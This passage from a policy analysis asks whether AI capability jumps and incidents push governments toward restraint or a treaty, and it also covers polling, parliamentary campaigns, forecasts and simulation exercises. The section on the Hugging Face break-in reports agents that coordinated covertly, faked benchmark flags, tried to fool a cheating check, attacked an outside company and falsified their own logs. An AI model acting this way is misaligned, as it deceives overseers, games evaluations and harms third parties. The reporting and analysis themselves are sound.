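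Warnings from AI developers also helped prompt governments to act. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, met all three that month and announced the AI safety summit two weeks later.

Rivalry between the US and China grew in the same period. On 17 October 2023, two weeks before the Bletchley summit, the US government stopped NVIDIA from selling China the chips it had designed to fit just inside earlier export limits. The earlier limits date from October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT's release, so ChatGPT did not start the contest over chips.

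### DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a free model that came close to OpenAI's best public reasoning model. A week later NVIDIA lost nearly $600 billion of its market value in a day, and Trump said American industry needed to be "laser-focused on competing to win".

Few if any governments appear to have moved towards restraint because of R1. A summit in Paris three weeks later produced a statement, but France had planned the summit long before R1, and the United States refused to sign. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates that the future would be won "by building", not "by hand-wringing about safety", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

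In April the Commerce Department began to require a licence for the H20, the strongest AI chip that NVIDIA could still sell to China, citing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. A day after NVIDIA disclosed the requirement, a House committee published a report that named DeepSeek and called for tighter controls. In July, during trade talks over rare minerals, the government told NVIDIA that it would grant the licences. R1 may have helped to bring about the requirement, but the government relaxed it after three months for the sake of trade.

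Some American decisions that look like reactions to R1 had other causes. Trump revoked Biden's safety order on the day R1 came out, but that was also his first day in office, and he had promised during the campaign to revoke it.

R1 also alarmed governments, but the reaction was different from the one to GPT-4 and resembled the one to Sputnik. R1 showed that a rival was close behind and could work cheaply, but it gave the American government no new reason to fear its own companies' models.

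### What Mythos could do

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. It gave selected companies access to the model instead of releasing it, so they could repair their own software. It called this work Project Glasswing and set aside up to $100 million in credits for it.

Anthropic described a leap in two skills, finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines them separately. For exploitation, Epoch combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index, on which Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025 (90% confidence interval 3 to 13 months) and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). In tests by Britain's AI Security Institute, Mythos completed one simulated attack in three of ten attempts, and no other model had completed it.

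The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. Twenty-one large organisations recorded 142% more serious flaws in April than their 2025 average, and 262% more in May. But companies had also begun to spend far more on looking for flaws, so an older model with the same budget might have found many of them. Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, a networking program that experts had already checked heavily.

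Governments reacted before most of this evidence existed. Three days after the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, called in finance leaders to discuss the danger to banks, according to GZERO Media's *Could Mythos prompt Trump admin U-turn on AI regulation?*. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reports that the White House then opposed Anthropic's plan to extend access from roughly 50 companies to 120. Officials were responding largely to Anthropic's own warning and to its unusual decision to hold back its best product.

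Some security specialists thought this was an overreaction. In Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), Isaac Evans, who runs the security company Semgrep, called Mythos "a real technical advance" but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about its effect on real attacks.

### The June order

By early May the White House was considering pre-release checks on new models, although it had spent its first year removing Biden's checks. The plan nearly failed. *Scott Bessent has been raising the alarm on AI policy* (Cai, Sakellariadis and colleagues, 2026) describes a turf fight in which Bessent thought a White House cyber official was moving too slowly. Trump called off the executive order on 21 May, and *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the decision to industry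 lobbying.

Trump signed a narrower order on 2 June, with a voluntary review of up to 30 days instead of the 90 allowed in a leaked draft. In the official text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), he justifies the order by saying that advanced AI capabilities "introduce new national security considerations". He doesn't mention Mythos or Anthropic. The case that Mythos caused the order therefore rests on timing and on outside accounts, such as *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, in which the Center for American Progress, an advocacy group, calls Mythos the trigger.

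The order sets up a capability threshold, which many treaty proposals need. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models", based on tests of their hacking ability. But the tests are classified, so no other country could check whether an American model had crossed the threshold.

Three days later Trump signed a memorandum on speeding up the use of AI for national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes the memorandum's instruction to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals". Within two months of Mythos, the government had asked developers for safety tests and told its own agencies to adopt AI faster.

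### How Washington took two models off the market

On 9 June Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5, a model of the same class with safeguards for general use. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals, including its own foreign staff in the United States, from both models. Anthropic could not separate foreigners from Americans at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

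The letter gave no specific reason, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic understood that someone had found a way around Fable's safeguards. In a demonstration the company watched, the method turned up a few minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Amazon had raised the alarm, and that the administration thought Anthropic had not taken it seriously.

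In a break from all earlier export law, the Commerce Department's new directive treated access to a model as an export and required a licence for access by any foreigner, anywhere in the world. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains that the department had advised since 2009 that using software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with staff in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

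On 26 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, but reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Anthropic restored both models on 1 July. Meanwhile, OpenAI had launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a wide release on 8 July. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) describes the result as a de facto licensing system. The June order rules out mandatory licences, but the description seems fair because a company that has seen a rival lose its best product will probably cooperate voluntarily.

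This was the strongest action any government took against a frontier developer after the five events, but it is much weaker evidence that a capability jump brings a treaty closer. The Commerce Department restricted who could use the models but left Anthropic free to train larger ones, and it cut off allies who had been using them for cyber defence. The framework that followed in August remains unpublished, and Conner asks whether it prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. If it does, national institutes could not carry out the checks of one another's findings that the conditional treaty would require. According to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), the framework also leaves out open models, which raises the question of how Washington will deal with Chinese ones.

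The government's motive is also uncertain. The Defense Department had been in a legal fight with Anthropic since February, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argues that it is hard to tell whether the action was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the government disliked.

### Mythos and the talks with China

Governments moved further up the scale in response to Mythos than to any of the other events. Before Trump visited Beijing in May, the United States and China quietly explored an emergency channel for AI. Officials attributed this to alarm over Mythos in both capitals, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). A former official who had urged the incoming Trump team to continue an earlier dialogue said it had shown little interest at the time, but that this had changed "in the past few weeks". On 19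 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue between their governments.

Officials' statements are better evidence of cause than timing alone, but most of these officials were unnamed and had reason to make the talks sound important. The talks also had a narrow aim. Brookings quotes Bessent describing a protocol to make sure that "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models". The superpowers had cooperated in the same way against the spread of nuclear weapons.

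Bessent also said it was "of utmost importance" to keep the American lead over China, and that this lead was the reason Beijing wanted to talk (Lawder 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). If Bessent is right, the jump in capability made China willing to talk by making it more afraid of losing. A country with that fear may accept limits, but it will also try to catch up.

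### The break-in at Hugging Face

The best account of the incident is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). On 8 July OpenAI began giving tens of thousands of AI agents tasks from ExploitGym, a benchmark in which a model must break into software through a known flaw. An agent proves it has succeeded by retrieving a secret string called a flag. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the flaw didn't allow a break-in.

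OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But they all installed software from the same internal store, and some of those with impossible tasks noticed traces of one another there. One agent began leaving messages in the store. About 1,200 agents eventually used it as a message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files.

Within hours the agents had worked out how to generate the flag for any task. They believed an automated scorer would read their records and disqualify any agent that had cheated, so instead of simply submitting the flags, hundreds of them tried to fool this check, with some assigning work to others. OpenAI had not built the check. On 11 July about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. Agents joined even though they recognised that the attack was outside their task. The attack wound down on 12 July after many of the agents' runs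 ended, and METR doesn't know why so many ended at once.

The agents also learned to falsify their own records by making one command look like another. METR found small falsifications in about 7% of the records it checked. An inspector who relied on a developer's logs for verification could therefore be reading records the AI had altered.

METR's access to OpenAI shows what an international investigator might face. Three METR researchers spent six days there, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. The roughly 1,300 records they had were so long that they delegated much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. METR also acknowledges that its worry about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of its choices about what to publish. A treaty that gave investigators a right of entry would remove that worry.

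#### What governments did next

The leaders' call of 21 September provides the clearest official link between an event and a response. One reason given in the text on the Finnish president's website is that AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and "gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems". The text doesn't name OpenAI or Hugging Face, but it plainly describes incidents of this kind. The voluntary promises in the White House accord and the Paris declaration followed within four months of the break-in.

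Some authorities turned to laws they already had. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI* (2026). After disclosures that OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had escaped from tests, the European Commission also planned to investigate both companies. Members of Congress introduced a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act.

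Planning for the US–China dialogue and incident channel announced in September began before the break-in. The two presidents had agreed on a dialogue in May, and officials had been discussing an emergency channel even earlier. Quartz (2026) reported in July that Bessent would lead the American side in talks before Xi's September visit. The break-in may have made those talks more urgent, but Mythos is more likely to have prompted them.

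The six months after the break-in end on 11 January 2027, so a stronger response could still come.

### The proofs of autumn 2026

On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours (Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"*, 2026). A proof of half of the Yang–Mills problem followed in October, and mathematicians used AI to prove the Riemann hypothesis in November. These results demonstrated much stronger reasoning than Mythos had.

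No government seems to have proposed a limit on AI because of mathematical results like the Navier–Stokes proof. Six days after that result, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). A proof about fluids doesn't threaten banks, and few officials can judge how hard it was.

Governments did respond when the mathematics concerned security. On 30 November Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of new encryption standards meant to resist quantum computers, and one paper contained a new attack. Three days later the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced that it had assessed the work and remained confident in its standards (*NIST Statement on Implications of Recent Research on Cryptographic Security*, 2026). This response is only the first step of the scale,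 but it suggests that officials react much more to a threat to something they are responsible for than to general signs of intelligence in AI systems.

### The five cases side by side

| Event | Highest step towards restraint within six months | Best evidence that the event caused it | Step in the race |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT and GPT-4 | National rule, in China | Timing; American companies' promises do name GPT-4 | Tighter US chip controls, October 2023 |
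| DeepSeek's R1 | Statement, which the United States refused to sign | None; France had already planned the summit | Licences for H20 chips, April 2025 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | US–China dialogue and incident channel | Officials attributed the talks to alarm over Mythos | Memorandum on national security uses, June 2026 |
| Hugging Face break-in | Voluntary commitments, so far | The leaders' call cites AI systems that gained unauthorised access | New US chip rule, November 2026 |
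| Mathematical proofs | Statement on encryption, so far | The statement answers new research | New US chip rule, November 2026 |

The November rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It took effect on 19 November, the same month Trump and Xi verbally agreed on "joint guardrails". Only its timing connects it to the break-in or the proofs. The case that a jump in capability led to tighter chip controls is stronger for R1, since a congressional committee, at least, explicitly linked the two.

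### Other explanations

The AI industry persuaded Trump to drop one order, and the order that replaced it doesn't compel companies to share information about their latest models. Lobbying therefore helps explain why the American response was limited, but it doesn't explain why the White House wrote an order at all, because the companies that lobbied didn't want one.

Elections probably affected Trump's tone. Kahn notes that much of the president's movement favours regulation. In early November, around the midterm elections, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they didn't leave the country far behind China (Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed*, 2026). American elections don't explain why China agreed to talk in May.

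Trade gave the US and Chinese presidents a reason to meet regardless of developments in AI. Their September summit also extended their trade truce by two months (Yang, 2026, *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*). Trade could explain the summit better than its agenda does. *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (Atlantic Council, 2026) attributes AI's place at the top of that agenda to concern about catastrophic risks.

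**Warnings from company leaders** are the hardest to separate from the events. The September call cites both the incidents and the fears of scientists and executives that AI is developing too fast to manage. Altman and Amodei had both called for a slower pace and for talks with China while continuing to build better models. But their influence was limited. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (Forlini, 2026) cites experts who expected the presidents to reject a slowdown, and the summit produced none. With Mythos, the warning and the event were almost the same, because outsiders learned of the model's abilities from Anthropic, the company restricting it. A government that distrusted Anthropic might have dismissed the claim as marketing.

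**Gradual learning** may explain much of the Trump administration's change of policy. The Congressional Research Service finds that some tasks in the June order resemble those in Biden's 2023 order, and the US–China dialogue revived one that began in 2024. The administration had dropped both approaches, then returned to versions of them within a year and a half. Mythos may have affected only the timing of a reversal that was likely anyway.

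The reaction to Mythos also reflected the influence of one official, Treasury Secretary Bessent. He oversaw the financial system that Mythos seemed to threaten and became the main negotiator with China on AI. Lawfare calls his role in White House AI policy since Mythos "outsized". The same model might have led to much less government action under a different Treasury Secretary.

### Capability jumps compared with incidents

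Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in are the most useful events to compare, since they came three months apart and both concerned hacking. Birkland's theory of focusing events would predict a stronger government reaction to the break-in, because it had a real victim, whereas Mythos had hurt nobody when governments reacted to it. So far, though, the two leading powers have reacted less to the break-in than to Mythos, perhaps because Mythos made a banking disaster easy to imagine.

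After capability jumps, governments mainly argued over who should have the technology, which meant chips after GPT-4 and R1 and the models themselves after Mythos. After the break-in, they called for independent testing, incident reporting and ways to shut a model down. Those demands are much closer to what an oversight agreement would contain, although most of the countries making them had no frontier developers.

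GPT-4 is a partial exception to this pattern, because it led to promises about testing without any large accident. Mythos and the break-in also differ in other ways that make them hard to compare. The break-in was itself a display of new ability, since hundreds of agents had organised themselves to attack a company. By July the US government had also already built its review system in response to Mythos, so it had less left to do.

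### What five events can show

These events are famous partly because governments reacted to them, so a fair test would also include jumps in capability that officials ignored. For example, OpenAI's o1, the first widely used reasoning model, was a large technical advance in September 2024 but drew little response from governments.

Governments also issue declarations so often that one will soon follow almost any AI event. They held major AI summits in November 2023, May 2024, February 2025 and February 2026. A date picked at random between the first and last summits had about a 65% chance of falling in the six months before a summit. Timing alone is therefore weak evidence that an event caused a statement, unless the people who wrote the statement link the two, in the text or elsewhere.

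The United States tightened its controls on chip exports to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released, and again in December 2024, before DeepSeek released R1. Some of the controls that followed a capability jump would therefore have come without one.

None of the five events has led to a treaty on frontier AI within six months. WAICO's founding agreement came three months after Mythos, but China had proposed it a year earlier. The evidence is limited, because only three of the five six-month periods have ended. Even if each event had a 60% chance of producing a treaty, independently of the others, there would be a 6% chance that three events produced none. Six months is also short for diplomacy, since even the hotline agreement of 1963 took eight months.

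These cases are more useful for disproving simple rules than for measuring effects. R1 shows that a visible jump in capability doesn't always bring rivals closer to an agreement, and Mythos shows that a jump can do more than make them race. An obvious difference between the two is who owned the model. The US government was frightened by Mythos, which was built in the US, and learned from R1 that a Chinese competitor was catching up. A Chinese model with the abilities of Mythos would be a good test of whether ownership is what matters, because Washington would have reason both to fear it and to outdo it.

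## Surveys, forecasts and simulation exercises

How a government reacts to an AI event depends partly on what its voters will accept. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) found that 64% of US adults thought AI was developing too quickly and 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Majorities of both Democrats (76%) and Republicans (54%) said "too quickly". About eight in ten adults wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority. The pollsters interviewed 2,140 people between 24 and 28 September, a few days after the leaders' call, and report a margin of error of 2.9 points.

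This measures unease, not support for a treaty. The Trump administration could agree with the eight in ten without signing anything, since it has discussed human control with China while rejecting international rules. The unease also gives neither party a clear reason to act. Only 31% of adults approved of Trump's handling of AI, but 23% trusted the Democrats more on the subject, 21% the Republicans and 39% neither.

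### How the alternatives change the answer

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) shows this best, because the institute asked the same 1,007 likely voters in June to choose between several pairs of options. One option was a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, until research proved them safe. Another was mandatory standards requiring companies to guard their most advanced models against extreme risks, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory standards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

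Other polls fit this pattern. The Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, gave people four options for the pace of AI development. Thirty per cent wanted companies to stop until someone could evaluate the safety of powerful systems, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* likewise reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it.

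Support for a ban is higher when people judge it alone. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that just under two thirds of American adults favour an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe, a policy the institute campaigns for. *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reports that over half of American voters oppose companies building superintelligence. *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports that 68% of voters supported a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. That story appeared on 10 September, but lawmakers unveiled the bill on 23 September (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), so the voters were probably judging a short description. The bill would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence.

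| What Americans were choosing between | Source | Support for stopping |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A temporary ban or mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21% |
| Four options for the pace of development | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30% |
| A temporary ban or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63% |
| For or against a pause until AI is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, October 2025 | Just under two thirds |
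| For or against a bill to pause AI and ban superintelligence | Common Dreams, September 2026 | 68% |

Campaigners for a halt can accurately quote the bottom of this table, and their opponents the top. The polls that offer a middle option seem the better guide to a real negotiation, because governments could also choose an oversight agreement. On that basis, the American public would prefer oversight to a halt. The AI Policy Institute used an opt-in online panel, so its exact percentages are less reliable than AP-NORC's. But the 42-point swing is too large for that to explain, because the same people answered both questions.

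The institute also asked whether the United States should coordinate with its allies on AI standards. Fifty-five per cent said yes and 26% said no. Coordination was the least popular of the 15 measures for which the institute compared the parties, while 86% supported a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. An agreement with China would presumably be less popular than coordination with allies.

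### What happens when pollsters mention China

Several pollsters have asked Americans to weigh safety against the race with China. In December 2025 Fox News found that eight in ten voters favoured careful development to manage the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority chose stricter rules even if the United States might lose its lead.

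Many Americans still care about the lead. In a June 2026 survey by the Pew Research Center (2026), about four in ten called it extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in AI, and only 22% called it not too important or not at all important. Someone can hold that view and still answer the Fox question cautiously, because "careful" development sounds sensible and the downside is vague. A question that specified the downside, such as a two-year delay in new medicines, might get a different answer.

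An older poll gives some idea of how much the China argument can change people's views. The America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling operation, asked Americans whether they wanted policies that let the country develop AI as quickly as possible, then asked again after having them consider the threat of China becoming the world leader. Support rose by 14 points, to 33%, still well short of a majority. The poll dates from 2024 or earlier, and the sponsor had its own view about China, but asking before and after is more informative than asking once.

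The same poll found that 74% of Americans, and 66% of Democrats, did not trust the Chinese Communist Party to comply with an agreement to limit AI. This distrust could be a reason to oppose a treaty or to favour inspections, depending on whether people think inspectors would catch cheating.

An experiment that shows people agreements with different costs, members and inspectors would be the best way to find out which terms matter. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) comes close to this. Before an experiment on ways of regulating AI, the researchers ask people how far they agree that their country should work with others on global problems even if this reduces its sovereignty. This question is more relevant to a treaty than whether AI is frightening, because inspections reduce sovereignty.

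In a 2013 study of climate agreements, the political scientists Michael Bechtel and Kenneth Scheve showed people in the United States, Britain, France and Germany pairs of imaginary agreements with randomly varied terms. Higher costs to households reduced support, and broader participation increased it. People also preferred independent monitoring to having governments monitor themselves. If opinion on AI works the same way, American voters would prefer a treaty that included China, despite their distrust of it, provided that a neutral body monitored compliance.

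### Opinion outside the United States

Polls elsewhere are fewer but point the same way. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for ControlAI. It found that 60% favoured outlawing the development of AI smarter than humans, and 87% wanted a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release. In a 2025 study of 47 countries, including China, the University of Melbourne and KPMG found that about three quarters of people thought AI needed international laws. "International laws" could mean anything from privacy rules to a halt on AI development, so the figure mainly shows that people accept the general idea of international AI law.

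*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026) surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI that differed in how lethal they were and how much control humans kept. People who saw AI as risky were more supportive of these uses, although the researchers had expected them to be more opposed. The survey can't show why, but one plausible explanation is that people who think AI is dangerous want their own army to have it. If so, public fear of AI would not automatically help a treaty.

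Chinese public opinion is also a weaker guide to policy than American public opinion, because Chinese leaders do not face competitive elections and respondents may be careful about what they tell a pollster.

### What legislators have signed

ControlAI briefs legislators and then asks them to sign its statements. According to lgonza's *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, it had 125 signatories in Britain by 5 May 2026, 93 of them at Westminster and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About half of the politicians it met who were not already supporters went on to sign. The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and concludes that it recruited unusually fast, with about three full-time staff on the work. It discloses that its writers belong to a community that collaborates with ControlAI.

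The pace is impressive, but the signatories of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Britain did not endorse a treaty. The statement calls for "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems", which Parliament could pass without consulting any other country. The *Campaign Statement* for Canada goes much further and calls on the government to negotiate an international regime to prohibit superintelligence.

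By August 2026 ControlAI counted more than 30 Canadian supporters, after its staff had briefed over 120 MPs and senators. One signature accounts for much of that total. Martin Champoux signed on behalf of the Bloc Québécois, a party with about twenty MPs, and the June version of ControlAI's page named only 12 other people. A whole party's support carries more weight in a parliamentary vote than that of a few individuals, but it isn't evidence that each of those MPs has thought about inspections. In Germany the campaign had barely begun. In April, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for that country listed one supporter and still called on Canada to lead the negotiations, apparently because of a copying error.

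British legislators have since gone beyond the original statement. The September letter from more than 70 MPs and peers asked for a ban and an international agreement, which Britain could pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Stan reports that 15 former ministers signed it. The ban is in a bill that ControlAI drafted and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced. Bills from individual members instead of the government very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on 'superintelligent' AI*.

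Even a parliamentary debate on advanced AI takes time to arrange. *Ben Lake to call for restrictions on advanced AI in Commons debate* (Mansfield, 2026) announced that Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, would call for restrictions and an international agreement on 26 October. In mid-November, *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) still described the first Commons debate on the subject as upcoming.

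#### Why a signature is not a vote

Legislators give up nothing by signing, but voting for a halt would close part of an industry, and they would have to defend that to constituents and party leaders. Fewer legislators support a measure as the commitment grows. Roughly 46 of the British signatories in May were among the 650 members of the House of Commons. When Sobel proposed an amendment in March that would let ministers shut down data centres or AI systems in an emergency, 11 MPs co-sponsored it.

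Earlier campaigns show that such counts are unreliable predictors. According to the comparison that lgonza co-wrote, from 2005 Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, and Parliament passed one in 2008. Zero Hour has won the support of 246 MPs and peers for its climate bill since 2020, but the bill has not become law. The Conservative Environment Network lost more than 80 of its MPs at one election.

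Most of the signatories are also in Britain, where the government negotiates and ratifies treaties and the House of Commons can delay ratification but doesn't have to approve it. American senators, by contrast, could stop a treaty. ControlAI had briefed 18 members of Congress and staff in more than 90 congressional offices by spring 2026, but a briefing doesn't commit anyone to vote for a treaty.

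The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute released in October 2025, has the most signatures. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". The first signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, along with Susan Rice and Steve Bannon. By 3 November more than 65,000 people had signed, according to the Privacy and Access Council of Canada's *Statement on Superintelligence* (2025). People who sign an open statement choose themselves, so the total is weak evidence of what the public as a whole thinks. The text also leaves out the questions that would divide the signatories, including who would inspect whom.

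### Forecasts

Forecasters have published much more about when advanced AI will arrive than about whether governments will limit it. One reason is that "an AI agreement between the United States and China" is hard to define. The incident channel announced in September 2026 might already count, while a ratified treaty that limits training could be many years away or never come. Two forecasters who expect the same events could therefore give probabilities of 90% and 2% because they define an agreement differently.

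Some forecasts with specific dates bear on whether governments will choose racing or restraint. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that growing capabilities would get the American security establishment's attention and that the government would have some form of project to build AGI by 2027 or 2028. Events in 2026 fit the first part of this prediction better than the second. The US government has become far more involved, but it has reviewed and restricted companies' models instead of building its own.

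The AI Futures Project, a research group, has a plan with later dates. As Gan describes it, the United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI matched top human experts, and restart in 2040. This is a proposal, not a prediction, but the Montreal Protocol offers a rough check on the first date. It took 28 months from shock to signature. At that pace, the event that prompts a deal by the end of 2029 would have to happen by August 2027.

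Experts disagree about both the timing and the danger. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by the group AI Impacts, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A year earlier, that date was 2060. About 35% of the researchers said slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38% said faster progress would. The public is much more cautious, judging by the 77% in the Quinnipiac poll who wanted companies to slow down or stop, although much happened in the three years between the two surveys.

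*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* recommends asking AI experts in the United States and China what the risks are and how to deal with them. It predicts many contradictory answers and no clear majority, but argues that the survey would still be worth doing because it might reveal points on which experts in both countries agree. The paper also reports that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind favoured a slower pace when they spoke at the World Economic Forum in 2026, but doubted that an international agreement was feasible. Those doubts can be self-fulfilling, since a company that expects no agreement has a strong reason to keep up with its competitors.

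Ordinary people are similarly pessimistic. In the Future of Life Institute survey, most Americans thought that someone would develop superhuman AI, even though most also supported a pause.

### Exercises in which players act as governments

Simulation exercises can show how people behave when they face a crisis and a rival at the same time, which polls cannot do. The best documented is *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams play governments, including those of the United States and China, and leading AI companies. The teams decide what to research, how much to spend on safety and whether to negotiate, while facilitators introduce new technologies and crises.

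*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*, by Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues (2024), draws lessons from 43 games run over four years. International agreements emerged repeatedly, as did doubts about whether they would hold. Races made the simulated world less stable, and unexpected crises could change its course dramatically. This offers some support for the view that a shock can make an agreement possible, but the lessons come from facilitators' observations, not from a controlled comparison of games with and without a shock.

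The designers also built much of what the players discovered into the rules. In the game, transformative AI is achievable and dangerous, and a good outcome usually requires rivals to coordinate. Players who accept those rules have already accepted most of the case for a treaty. Real leaders may not share those assumptions, and they face lasting rivalries that the players don't.

The AI Futures Project has also run exercises, and about 25 of them informed *AI 2027*, the scenario it published in April 2025. In the scenario, a leading American company finds evidence that its newest AI is working against its developers, and the evidence leaks. The story then has two endings. In one, the company and the government press on because China is close behind, and AI eventually kills everyone. In the other, they slow down, build a safer system and later reach a deal with China. A close vote by a small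 committee decides which ending follows. It seems plausible that such a warning might settle little by itself, though the project chose to write the story this way.

RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises (2025) are narrower. In one, players act as senior American security officials after a series of cyberattacks and must respond before they know whether a foreign state, criminals or an AI out of control is responsible. Their choices depended heavily on whom or what they blamed. Because the exercise included only the American side, it could not test whether China would have agreed to anything. But it shows that a government could spend the crucial first days of a crisis suspecting its rival, a problem that polls about "an AI disaster" don't address.

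Scher and Thiergart write hypothetical scenarios that end in an agreement, without using players. In one, an American company builds an AI in early 2026 that can do almost all remote work, at a time when the United States has about 80% of the world's AI chips. China fears what will follow and threatens war, and the United States accepts inspections, mostly of American companies. China might get older models or a share of the economic gains in return.

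Events have gone differently so far. Chinese leaders responded to Mythos by agreeing to talks, and Washington has shown no sign of accepting one-sided inspections. The story still shows what would have to happen for a capability jump to produce a treaty by itself. China would have to make a threat of war that American leaders believed, and they would have to prefer accepting inspectors to testing the threat.

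### Would a warning shot create the will for a treaty?

People who want a treaty disagree about whether to count on a warning shot. MIRI and Forethought think one might open the way, while Miotti doesn't want governments to wait for it. Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, was more doubtful in *Warning Shots Probably Wouldn't Change The Picture Much* (2022). Soares pointed out that Covid-19 had not led governments to ban gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, and saw little reason to expect better after an AI accident. (Trump did restrict federal funding for dangerous research of this kind in May 2025, more than five years after the pandemic began and in one country.)

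Polling gives little support to the idea that a shock would create the political will that is missing. Quinnipiac University Poll asked in March and September 2026 whether AI would do more harm than good in people's daily lives. The answers hardly changed, with 53% expecting more harm in September, although Mythos and the break-in at Hugging Face both came between the two polls. Because the question is about daily life, it may miss a new fear of catastrophe. But most Americans already wanted restrictions before either event, so a shock has less support to add. The reaction to Mythos came from a few officials who were afraid for the banks, and warning shots, if they work, may work mainly on people like them.

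The evidence from legislators is similarly mixed. ControlAI had 125 supporters among British legislators in May and still advertised "over 125" in August, after the break-in. But in September, more than 70 parliamentarians signed a call for a ban and a treaty, a much stronger demand. The break-in may have made them bolder, or they might have signed the stronger text earlier if ControlAI had asked.

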